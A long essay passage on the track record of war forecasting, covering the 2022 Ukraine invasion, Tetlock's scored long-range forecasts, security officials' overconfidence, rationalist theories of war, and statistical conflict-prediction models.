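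The same project asked again before the full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022. It tried to contact every international relations scholar in the United States (Peterson, Tierney and Powers 2022, *Snap Poll 16*). Common Dreams (2022) reported the answers of 362 scholars, who replied between 16 December and 27 January, when more than 100,000 Russian troops were near the border. Of these scholars, 56 percent expected Russia to use force against Ukraine's army or in new parts of Ukraine within a year, 20 percent did not, and 24 percent didn't know.

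That is a much better result than in 2014, but the question was easier. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* objects that the question covered any new use of force, and that many people at the time were predicting something small. A scholar who expected Russian troops to advance a few miles in the east would have said yes, so the survey doesn't show how many foresaw an attack on the capital.

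American intelligence was more specific. In late 2021 it picked up signs of a possible Russian attack on Ukraine, and officials published their conclusions, partly to deter Russia and partly to rally Western governments. If deterrence had worked, the warning would have looked like a false alarm. The United States also passed the intelligence to Ukraine, where many officials struggled to believe it. The historian Hew Strachan, who calls the invasion "a shock but not a surprise", gives these details in his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

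Forecasters without access to secret intelligence disagreed. 80,000 Hours interviewed two of them in April 2022. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, had been asked in January whether Russia would invade, and had answered that an invasion didn't make sense, "so probably not". He now thinks he made the mistake that intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, assuming that the other side sees the situation as you do. He partly defends the habit, because forecasting would be nearly impossible if leaders were as likely to do foolish things as sensible ones.

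He changed his mind in February, when he saw Russia moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. A convincing bluff has to look like a real invasion, so troops at the border could have meant either. Moving blood is better evidence of an invasion because blood spoils, so an army that is only bluffing has less reason to move it.

Clay Graubard, who ran a forecasting website, had much higher probabilities, and he had them earlier.

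| Date | Graubard's probability of invasion | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 January | 62% | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Start of February | 88% | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| 20 or 21 February | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

He credits a theory of what each side wanted and what it would sacrifice to get it. He used the theory to judge which news mattered, such as whether talks over eastern Ukraine were making progress. He lowered his forecast when Russia and the United States negotiated in January and raised it again when the talks failed. By the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question.

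De Neufville thinks Graubard's 99 percent forecast of an invasion was too confident, even though the invasion came, because events that nobody has thought of could account for 2 percent on their own. The log score supports his point. Moving from 96 to 99 percent improved Graubard's score by only 0.03, but would have worsened it by 1.39 if there had been no invasion. The move raised his expected score only if the true chance of no invasion was below about 2.2 percent. Graubard himself wondered whether those last 3 points had been worth forty hours of work.

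A forecaster who said 33 percent in early February would have had a log score of 1.11, far worse than Graubard's. But this is a single event, and things with a one-in-three chance often happen. Only a longer record could show whether Graubard was more skilful or had just guessed higher.

### How the war in Ukraine would go

The same experts did much worse at predicting what would happen after the invasion. Cohen and O'Brien write in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (The Atlantic, 2024) that prominent analysts at the leading research organisations confidently predicted a Russian victory within weeks. De Neufville recalls that the American government reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within four days, and that this was one of the longer estimates. Russia failed to take Kyiv and had withdrawn from northern Ukraine by April.

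Cohen, a political scientist, and O'Brien, a historian, trace the error to a few shared beliefs. Analysts assumed that Russia's air force would control the skies, underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight and, as a summary of the report puts it, took Russia's military modernisation programme at face value. Cohen and O'Brien are most puzzled by how certain the analysts were, and in the report's abstract they find that certainty as remarkable as the failure itself.

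They also argue that the mistake did harm. Western governments hesitated to send advanced weapons partly because they thought Ukraine would be unable to use them or would collapse first. A pessimistic forecast could have helped make itself true in this way. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because governments were also afraid of provoking Russia.

De Neufville had expected Ukraine to hold out longer than most people thought it would, but he had mostly deferred to the military experts. He thinks he should have paid more attention to morale. Ukrainians were defending their homes, many of their soldiers had fought in the east since 2014, and some Russian soldiers didn't know they were going to war. He also underestimated how much American intelligence would help. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggests the error also arose because people spent so much effort in January and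 February on whether Russia would invade that few examined what would happen if it did.

Graubard was more surprised by how much the West helped Ukraine than by how Russia's army performed. He also doubted that Russia had done as badly as it seemed, because it had attacked with far less force than people assumed. In Iraq in 2003, the American-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles in one day, while Russia took ten to twelve days to fire as many at a larger and better-armed country. If he is right, analysts misjudged the size of the attack as well as the quality of the army.

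Responses to the report were mixed. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* agrees with its diagnosis and argues that undue pessimism about Ukraine persisted long after 2022. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* contrasts the correct intelligence about the invasion with the mistaken predictions of what came next. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) is more forgiving and argues that the start, course and end of wars are all inherently hard to predict.

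That reply is true, but it excuses only the experts' errors, not their certainty. If wars are so hard to predict, the analysts should have given a wide range of outcomes, including a long war. But Cohen and O'Brien's criticism also has weaknesses. Most of the predictions they criticise came without probabilities, so a reader can't distinguish an analyst who thought a quick Russian victory 70 percent likely from one who thought it certain. Cohen and O'Brien also strongly favour arming Ukraine, which gives them a reason to emphasise the errors that discouraged it.

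Misjudging the war's course also meant misjudging its severity. A war that ended in weeks might have killed tens of thousands of people, whereas this one has killed or wounded about a million, by the estimate given earlier.

### After the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 prompted new warnings of a world war. Richard Shirreff, a British general and former NATO deputy supreme commander in Europe, said that future historians would see the war as "the final catalyst for a third world war". He gave no date in that sentence, so it sets no deadline by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

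Polls with deadlines are easier to check. After Shirreff's warning, YouGov found that 53 percent of Britons thought a world war likely within five to ten years, up 12 points since April 2025. Expectations were already high before the war. In May 2025, Global News' *World War III imminent, many Americans and Europeans fear* reported figures of 41 to 55 percent in five European countries and 45 percent in the United States.

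A different poll, conducted for Politico in early 2026, asked about a world war by 2031. According to Politis' *Politico Poll*, 43 percent of people in Britain thought it likely, up from 30 percent in March 2025, and 46 percent in the United States, up from 38 percent. Among the five nations surveyed, only Germans on balance thought it unlikely. We will know by 2031 whether those who thought it likely were right, if people agree on what counts as a world war.

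### What the comparison with 1914 can predict

Many analysts now compare the present with the years before the First World War. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, published in November 2026, James Lindsay discusses the comparison with the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad. They see the same conditions today that existed in Europe before 1914. The major powers had been at peace for decades, and Europe was growing richer through trade. Power was shifting from Britain and France towards newer states such as Germany and the United States, and nationalism was rising.

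Westad doesn't think the resemblance makes another world war inevitable, but he concludes from it that leaders should end small conflicts before they spread. In June 1914, few Europeans thought an assassination in Sarajevo mattered outside the Balkans. Lindsay adds that leaders may have even less time now, because news travels instantly and artificial intelligence is taking over some decisions.

The comparison with 1914 is weaker evidence of a coming war than it seems, because the features that Lindsay and Westad list were also present in 1905 and 1911, when crises over Morocco passed without a general war.

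Lindsay dates the start of the European order that broke down in 1914 to the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871. One general war in those 43 years gives a rough rate of 2.3 percent a year, or 21 percent over a decade, barely above the historical rate. If we start in 1890, when Moltke gave his warning, the rate is about 4 percent a year, or 35 percent over a decade. Both figures rest on a single war and are probably too high, since people choose this period because it ended in war. Anyone who thinks the danger today is much greater needs evidence from the present, such as what China's leaders intend for Taiwan.

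The comparison is even less help with severity, because no one had nuclear weapons in 1914.

Historians also disagree about what went wrong in 1914, and the practical lesson depends on who is right. Lindsay thinks leaders drifted into a war that none of them wanted. If so, better communication between governments in a crisis should help. But Westad also says that some people in 1914 thought that, if war was coming, it had better come "now rather than later", and the research on war plans described earlier suggests that many commanders knew how long and terrible it could be. Leaders who think that way choose war knowing the risks, so a hotline would do little to stop them. Persuading them that waiting won't leave their country weaker is more likely to work.

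## Forecasts written down in advance and later scored

To get a fairer record than a collection of famous predictions, researchers write a list of questions in advance, ask for a probability and a deadline on each, and later score every answer. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast contrasts this method with "cherry picking" a good or bad past prediction.

Few long-range forecasts have been written down in advance and later scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews old forecasting exercises and concludes that it is hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were too vague to check and the forecasters seldom said how confident they were.

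In one early exception, a panel organised in January 1964 by RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military, put the chance of "another major war" at 10 percent within ten years and 25 percent within 25 years. According to Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), the experts, about fifteen in each round, answered questionnaires separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and could then revise their own. They thought a major war was most likely to grow out of a political crisis (45 percent) or a smaller war (37 percent), and less likely to start by accident (11 percent) or with a surprise attack (7 percent).

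Both deadlines passed without a world war, so the panel's Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.06. A forecaster using the historical rate of 2 percent a year would have given probabilities of 18 and 40 percent and scored 0.03 and 0.16. The panel did better, but a forecaster who said zero would have done better still. A fairer test needs many questions, including some where the event happens.

### What "Expert Political Judgment" found

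The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran such a test for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the Journal of Accountancy, he collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question asked forecasters to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Most questions looked one to five years ahead.

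The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. They also struggled to beat experts from other fields, or a simple rule that projected past rates of change. A minority did somewhat better. Tetlock called them foxes because they drew on many ideas, unlike the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea.

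Tetlock and colleagues reject the claim, often attributed to the book and reported in the Journal of Accountancy, that experts forecast no better than monkeys throwing darts. On a question with three possible outcomes, a random pick is right a third of the time, so experts who were right 70 percent of the time when they claimed 90 percent confidence were overconfident but did know something. Still, CXO Advisory says in its summary of the book that the average forecaster "barely beats" random guessing, although the experts did outperform undergraduates.

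The book also doesn't show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data on that. Tetlock had asked some questions with a 25-year horizon, but nobody could score them all until 2022.

### Bombs and borders, 25 years on

Thirteen people answered the long-range questions in 1988, including four experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In 1997, 34 people answered them, including eleven experts on proliferation and nine on borders and secession. The others in both years were highly educated generalists.

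In both years Tetlock asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The table gives the average Brier scores over all three horizons and the scores of two simple rules.

| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Always forecast the base rate | Always forecast no change |
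|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the rate at which the events turned out to happen. Experts and non-experts still beat it on both proliferation and borders. Experts were clearly better than non-experts on proliferation, but the difference on borders was small enough to be due to chance.

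The proliferation experts did better mainly because they were good at distinguishing likely proliferators from unlikely ones. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), gives the average 25-year forecast for each country, some of which are listed below.

| Country | Declared and tested a bomb? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, 1998 | 75% | 54% |
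| North Korea | Yes, 2006 | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes, 1998 | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Non-experts thought Iraq was almost as likely as Pakistan to acquire nuclear weapons, while experts put the two countries' chances 34 points apart. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

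The experts were further off than the non-experts on Iran. But if Iran had built a bomb, as many people thought it nearly did, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. That advantage would have shrunk, but not disappeared, if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built bombs too.

### False alarms and misses

Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that experts would exaggerate the dangers they studied, since their careers depend on those dangers seeming important. To check, they counted a forecast above 50 percent as a false alarm if the event didn't happen, and one below 50 percent as a miss if it did. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of actual events that forecasters had rated more than 50 percent likely, leaving out forecasts of exactly 50 percent.

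| Group | False alarms among forecasts above 50% | Misses among forecasts below 50% | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 23% (15 of 66) | 2% (18 of 792) | 74% |
| Proliferation, non-experts | 45% (37 of 83) | 4% (65 of 1,711) | 41% |
| Borders, experts | 24% (18 of 74) | 9% (96 of 1,066) | 37% |
| Borders, non-experts | 27% (41 of 151) | 10% (214 of 2,238) | 34% |

The suspicion was wrong, because proliferation experts raised false alarms about half as often as non-experts and still caught far more of the real cases. On borders, the main error was missing changes that did happen. Both groups failed to foresee nearly two-thirds of them, and their forecasts were on average too low.

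Poast suggests that expertise helped with proliferation because the subject is technical. A well-informed newspaper reader can follow a border dispute but is likely to underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose argument Tetlock and colleagues describe, thinks expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everybody. On this view, borders change for too many different reasons for experts to learn a pattern.

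Great-power war probably resembles border change more than nuclear proliferation. It can start in many ways, and it requires no technical step, such as enriching uranium, that specialists can watch for. Several of the border questions were about possible wars, including one between Russia and Ukraine. If the resemblance holds, experts on war may forecast great-power war no better than well-read generalists.

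Poast also objects that yes-or-no questions leave out the conditions on which good theories depend. His example is Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast of a more violent Europe, which was conditional on NATO dissolving. NATO survived, so the forecast was never tested, and Poast is too generous in calling it "quite accurate" on those grounds. His broader point is sound, and Tetlock and colleagues accept it. A government told there is a 30 percent chance of Iran getting the bomb also needs to know what would raise or lower that chance.

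### The nuclear-war forecasts of 1997

The 1997 group also estimated how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting a warning shot. These are the average answers of the proliferation experts and of everyone else.

| Period | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (to 2007) | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years (to 2022) | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years (to 2047) | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years (to 2097) | 40% | 42% |

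The 50-year figures are means, though Williams and colleagues later reported them as medians. The experts' averages fit a fairly steady risk of about 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year. The non-experts' averages fit a risk that starts at about 1.4 percent a year and falls to about 0.5 percent over the century. The non-experts may have expected the danger to fade, or they may not have raised their estimates enough for the longer periods.

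Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts scored better. But the two groups nearly agree about 2047 and 2097, so the experts' better score doesn't help us choose between the two groups' long-range forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues then asked what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had happened. The scores below are averages across the 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

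| What happened | Brier, experts | Brier, non-experts | Log, experts | Log, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking under either score. The same is true whenever the group with the better record gave the catastrophe a lower probability.

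The log score penalizes those low forecasts more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a nuclear war would come either in the first ten years or not at all before 2022. The experts' forecasts then had the better expected score unless the chance of war was above about 30 percent under the Brier score, or about 17 percent under the log score.

Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the log score for catastrophes. They think the Brier score suits routine events, where no single outcome matters enormously. For heavy-tailed events, they want forecasters to share society's interest in not underestimating the worst cases, and the log score gives forecasters a stronger incentive to avoid doing so.

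The study's data are poorly suited to log scoring. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of the proliferation and border forecasts were zero. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers treated each zero as 1 percent when calculating log scores, so someone who thought an event had a one-in-a-million chance got the same score as someone who thought it had a 4 percent chance.

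The samples were also tiny, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The evidence on proliferation is thinner than the number of questions suggests. The 126 questions across both years and all three horizons included ten cases of a country going nuclear, but those cases came from only three countries, with Pakistan accounting for five. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of success. The study shows that some experts can foresee some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible, but it does not show that such skill is common.

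### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, an American senator who had helped create a programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, sent a survey to 132 national security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world.

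| Period | Median | Average | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 16.4% | 0.01 |
| 10 years | 20% | 29.2% | 0.04 |

There was no such attack. CBS News reported only the averages, which a few very high answers had pulled up. Four people were certain that a nuclear attack would happen within ten years, so they receive the worst possible Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score.

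The ten-year median is four times the average that Tetlock's proliferation experts gave in 1997. Fear of terrorism after the September 2001 attacks probably explains much of the difference, since 79 percent of Lugar's respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack.

An event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen, so Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, misread the five-year estimates when it remarked that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for them to be valid. The ten-year estimates are hard to refute even when several are combined. The median respondent also gave a 20 percent chance to a deadly biological attack by terrorists and a 40 percent chance to a radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a large part of a city. If the three risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them was still about 38 percent.

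Lugar's respondents made one clear mistake, which was to overestimate how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The true number is at most one. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, though some respondents may have thought it already had one. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, 60 expected at least two new nuclear states.

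The forecasts Tetlock collected were much closer. The experts' average 25-year forecasts for each country add up to nearly four new nuclear states, and there were three. The two groups differed in other ways, but judging one country at a time may have helped, because naming six countries that will get the bomb is harder than saying that six will.

### Overconfidence among security officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested a much larger group that was also closer to the people who decide on war. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. They were attending military colleges in North America and Europe. Each person read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated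 the chance that each was true.

When the officials were 90 percent sure that a statement was true, they were right 57 percent of the time. When they gave a statement a 10 percent chance of being true, it was true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped, and 96 percent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

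Friedman also found that the officials too readily believed whatever statement they saw. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to the two versions of a question should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 in 244 of them. If the same bias affects forecasts of war, asking "Will there be a war?" will produce higher estimates of the chance of war than asking "Will peace last?"

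Brief training improved officials' scores. Friedman gave some randomly chosen officials a short text about how overconfident earlier groups had been, and they spent about two minutes on it. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Both averages are worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time.

These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about current facts. The officials were even more overconfident on the questions about the future, though those may have been harder. Careful analysis can produce different errors. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. He also cites a study of 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved over time.

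His figures also can't be used to correct a forecast of war, for example by raising a 10 percent chance to 32 percent. The proportion of true statements in a survey depends on who writes it, and great-power wars are much rarer than true statements in such a survey.

### Superforecasters on short questions

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were less overconfident than Friedman's officials. The project recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. When they gave an event a 95 percent chance, it happened about 85 percent of the time. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that an hour of online training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percent, and that selecting the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, improved it by 25 to 40 percent.

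This is strong evidence of skill because the project asked many questions and scored the answers soon after people gave them. Superforecasters are still sometimes wrong, as de Neufville was when he doubted that Ukraine would be invaded. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, an online discussion of the project's results, says we can't know how fast their accuracy would have fallen on questions that looked much further ahead, though the data are compatible with a fairly slow decline.

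Tetlock and colleagues worry that, for wars and other heavy-tailed events, the best forecasters could be the most likely to miss a rare catastrophe, because the habits that make them accurate on ordinary questions include expecting things to go on much as before. The tournaments are therefore a reason to take seriously the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, but only a weak reason to prefer it to the experts' 5 percent.

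## Why experts misjudge wars

A forecast of war can go wrong because nobody could have known the outcome in advance, or because the forecaster misused the evidence. Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asks how much each cause has contributed to failed forecasts so far. Training and better data can reduce mistakes, but they can't remove uncertainty that even a perfect analyst would face.

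Any explanation also has to account for both false alarms and failures to foresee war. A bias toward alarm might explain why so many people predicted a nuclear war in the twentieth century, but not why London investors were so calm in early July 1914.

### A war both sides would rather avoid

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fail to reach it. He imagines two countries dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each country more than $30 is better for both than war.

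Unequal strength moves this range but doesn't close it. If country A has an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both gain from any split that gives A between $60 and $100. In general, if A wins with probability p, and war costs the two countries c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of fighting added together. It could disappear if leaders liked taking risks or couldn't divide what they were fighting over, but Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because governments can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Greed or the lack of a world government can therefore explain a war only if something also stops the two sides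 from settling.

Hidden information can leave two countries with no peaceful settlement that satisfies both. In Fearon's example, they are dividing $100 and war costs each of them $20. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split gives both that much. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" meant 95 percent, Russia would insist on $75 and Japan on $30, which is $5 more than there is to divide. Japan, which had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, won the war.

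Russia and Japan could in principle have shared what they knew, but each side in a dispute has reason to bluff. Russia would not have believed Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its attack by revealing its war plan. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but a bluffing minister would have said the same. Governments can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops or staking their reputation on it, but these steps are convincing only because they make war more likely.

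War can also start when neither side is hiding anything, if one side can't be trusted to keep a promise. Suppose two countries divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Country A would have a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year but an 80 percent chance next year. The table shows how much money each country can expect over the two years.

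| | A (rising) | B (declining) |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | $20 | $140 |
| A gets $25 and B $75 in both years | $50 | $150 |
| The same split this year, then A takes everything | $125 | $75 |

Both countries prefer the steady split to war. But next year a war will be worth nothing to B, so A could demand the whole $100 and B would give in. Even if A handed over all of this year's money, B would get only $100 in total, less than the $140 it expects from fighting now, so B attacks. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war of this kind.

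### What outsiders cannot observe

Hidden information hampers forecasters as well as governments. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that whatever both sides know about each other's strength and resolve already shapes the terms they offer. A dispute must therefore turn into war because of something that at least one side doesn't know, and outsiders are unlikely to know it either. Researchers can rule out war between most pairs of countries, because they have no serious quarrel or no means of fighting each other. But Gartzke expects researchers to do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars.

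Gartzke extends Fearon's example by hiding B's cost of war from A. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Gartzke reasons that A will demand what an average opponent would just accept, so war is as likely as peace. This overstates the danger because it leaves out what A loses if B fights. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $50, A does best to demand $65, and B then fights only 30 percent of the time. Gartzke's main point still holds, though. An analyst who knew all this could say "30 percent" and be well calibrated, but couldn't tell which opponents will fight and which will give in.

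The argument accounts for false alarms as well as missed wars. A bluffing country tries to look like one that means to fight, so some alarming preparations lead to nothing and some real ones look like a bluff, as Russia's did to many people in January 2022.

Gartzke sets preventive wars aside as rare, partly because governments would try hard to avoid such destructive wars. This weakens the argument if Taylor is right that they are the usual kind of great-power war, since anyone can see a large shift in power coming years ahead. But no one can tell from the shift alone when a war would start. China has been gaining on the United States for decades without a war between them.

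Secrets also become harder to keep as war approaches, because a government that has decided to attack has to move troops and supplies, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine. Gartzke's limit therefore matters much more for forecasts made years ahead than for those made in the final weeks. The limit also holds only if governments don't make systematic mistakes. If leaders are predictably overconfident, an outsider who knows this can sometimes forecast better than they can.

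### What computer models can forecast

Statistical models give some idea of how far anyone can predict war. One of the best known is VIEWS, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed with Uppsala University. It forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* reports that VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan, followed by Pakistan and Nigeria. All five places already had armed conflicts in 2025. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, was not in the top five.

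Models are much better at predicting that violence will continue than that it will start. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) found that models using only recent violence match or beat more complex ones, and that adding slow-changing background conditions often doesn't help. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models in an earlier competition did worse than a rule that forecast no change in deaths. Even sophisticated models failed to anticipate outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

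Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how much harder new conflicts are to forecast than renewed ones. They used monthly data on about 190 countries and counted an outbreak whenever armed conflict caused deaths after at least a month without any. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence. The monthly chance that violence resumes is close to 40 percent just after it stops, but only about 0.2 percent after ten years of peace.

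They compared a model that used only each country's history of violence with one that used only newspaper and news service coverage of the country. The score in the table is the chance that a model rates a random month before an outbreak as riskier than a random month before continued peace. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | All cases | After ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
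| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Past violence is almost useless for forecasting a new conflict, but news coverage helps. Researchers sorted more than four million articles into 30 topics. Before conflicts broke out in long-peaceful countries, the share of coverage about terrorism was almost twice its usual level, while the shares about trade and the economy were lower. Outsiders can therefore partly predict the start of a conflict from published news alone.

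News coverage also gives some warning of larger wars. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) reports that coverage of tensions usually rises well before a war between states. Chadefaux built a weekly risk index from a century of newspaper articles on 166 countries. Using only information available at the time, it forecast over 70 percent of large-scale wars and gave false alarms in 16 percent of observations. Because large wars are rare, even that rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. If one observation in a hundred came before a large war, then in 10,000 observations the index would catch about 70 of the 100 that did and raise about 1,600 false alarms. Only about 4 percent of its warnings would be right.

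The way researchers score their models can also cause the models to miss new wars. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that a model trained to minimise its average error gains little by warning of a rare outbreak. The paper's own model is built on recent violence, so it cannot capture outbreaks in places with no deaths in the previous year, which account for about 10 percent of deaths. According to Hegre and colleagues, 87 percent of monthly death counts for countries are zero, so the best single guess is usually zero as well. They now ask for a range of outcomes with probabilities, because an expected toll of 1.2 deaths could mean one or two deaths every month or a 1 percent chance of 120.

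All this is only indirect evidence about great-power war, since most of these conflicts are within states. *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, by the Dutch think tank HCSS, notes that the successes of such models had not extended to conflict between states. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) describes a study from 2000 in which a neural network predicted 17 percent of international conflicts and a conventional regression predicted none. But *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future* finds that data on specific disputes between two states improve forecasts of conflict between them.

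The past may also be becoming a worse guide. Uppsala University's conflict data programme recorded more conflicts between states in 2025 than in any other year since its records began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). Models are based mostly on data from decades when such conflicts were uncommon.

### Mistakes that better reasoning could prevent

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations.

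An invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone, because the first always includes the second. Yet the analysts' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for the invasion and break together, and 0.14 percent for the break alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but a planner who had asked about the detailed scenario would have received an estimate more than three times as high as one who had asked only about the break.

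This mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, may help explain why experts miss wars as well as why they raise false alarms, because the group that saw no scenario may have given too little weight to all the ways a break could come about. Similarly, people could overestimate the chance of a war over Taiwan because they have read detailed stories about it, and neglect wars that nobody has written stories about.

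An experiment published by Maya Bar-Hillel in 1973 shows how people misjudge events that have several chances to happen. People chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row, when 90% of the marbles are red | 48% |
| Draw red once, when 50% are red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries, when 10% are red | 52% |

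Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order. A scenario in which a border clash leads to an ultimatum, then mobilisation, then war is like the first bet, because every step has to happen. The chance of at least one war in seven decades is like the third, because a war in any of those decades is enough. People therefore tend to overestimate the risk from one particular chain of events and underestimate the risk that builds up over time.

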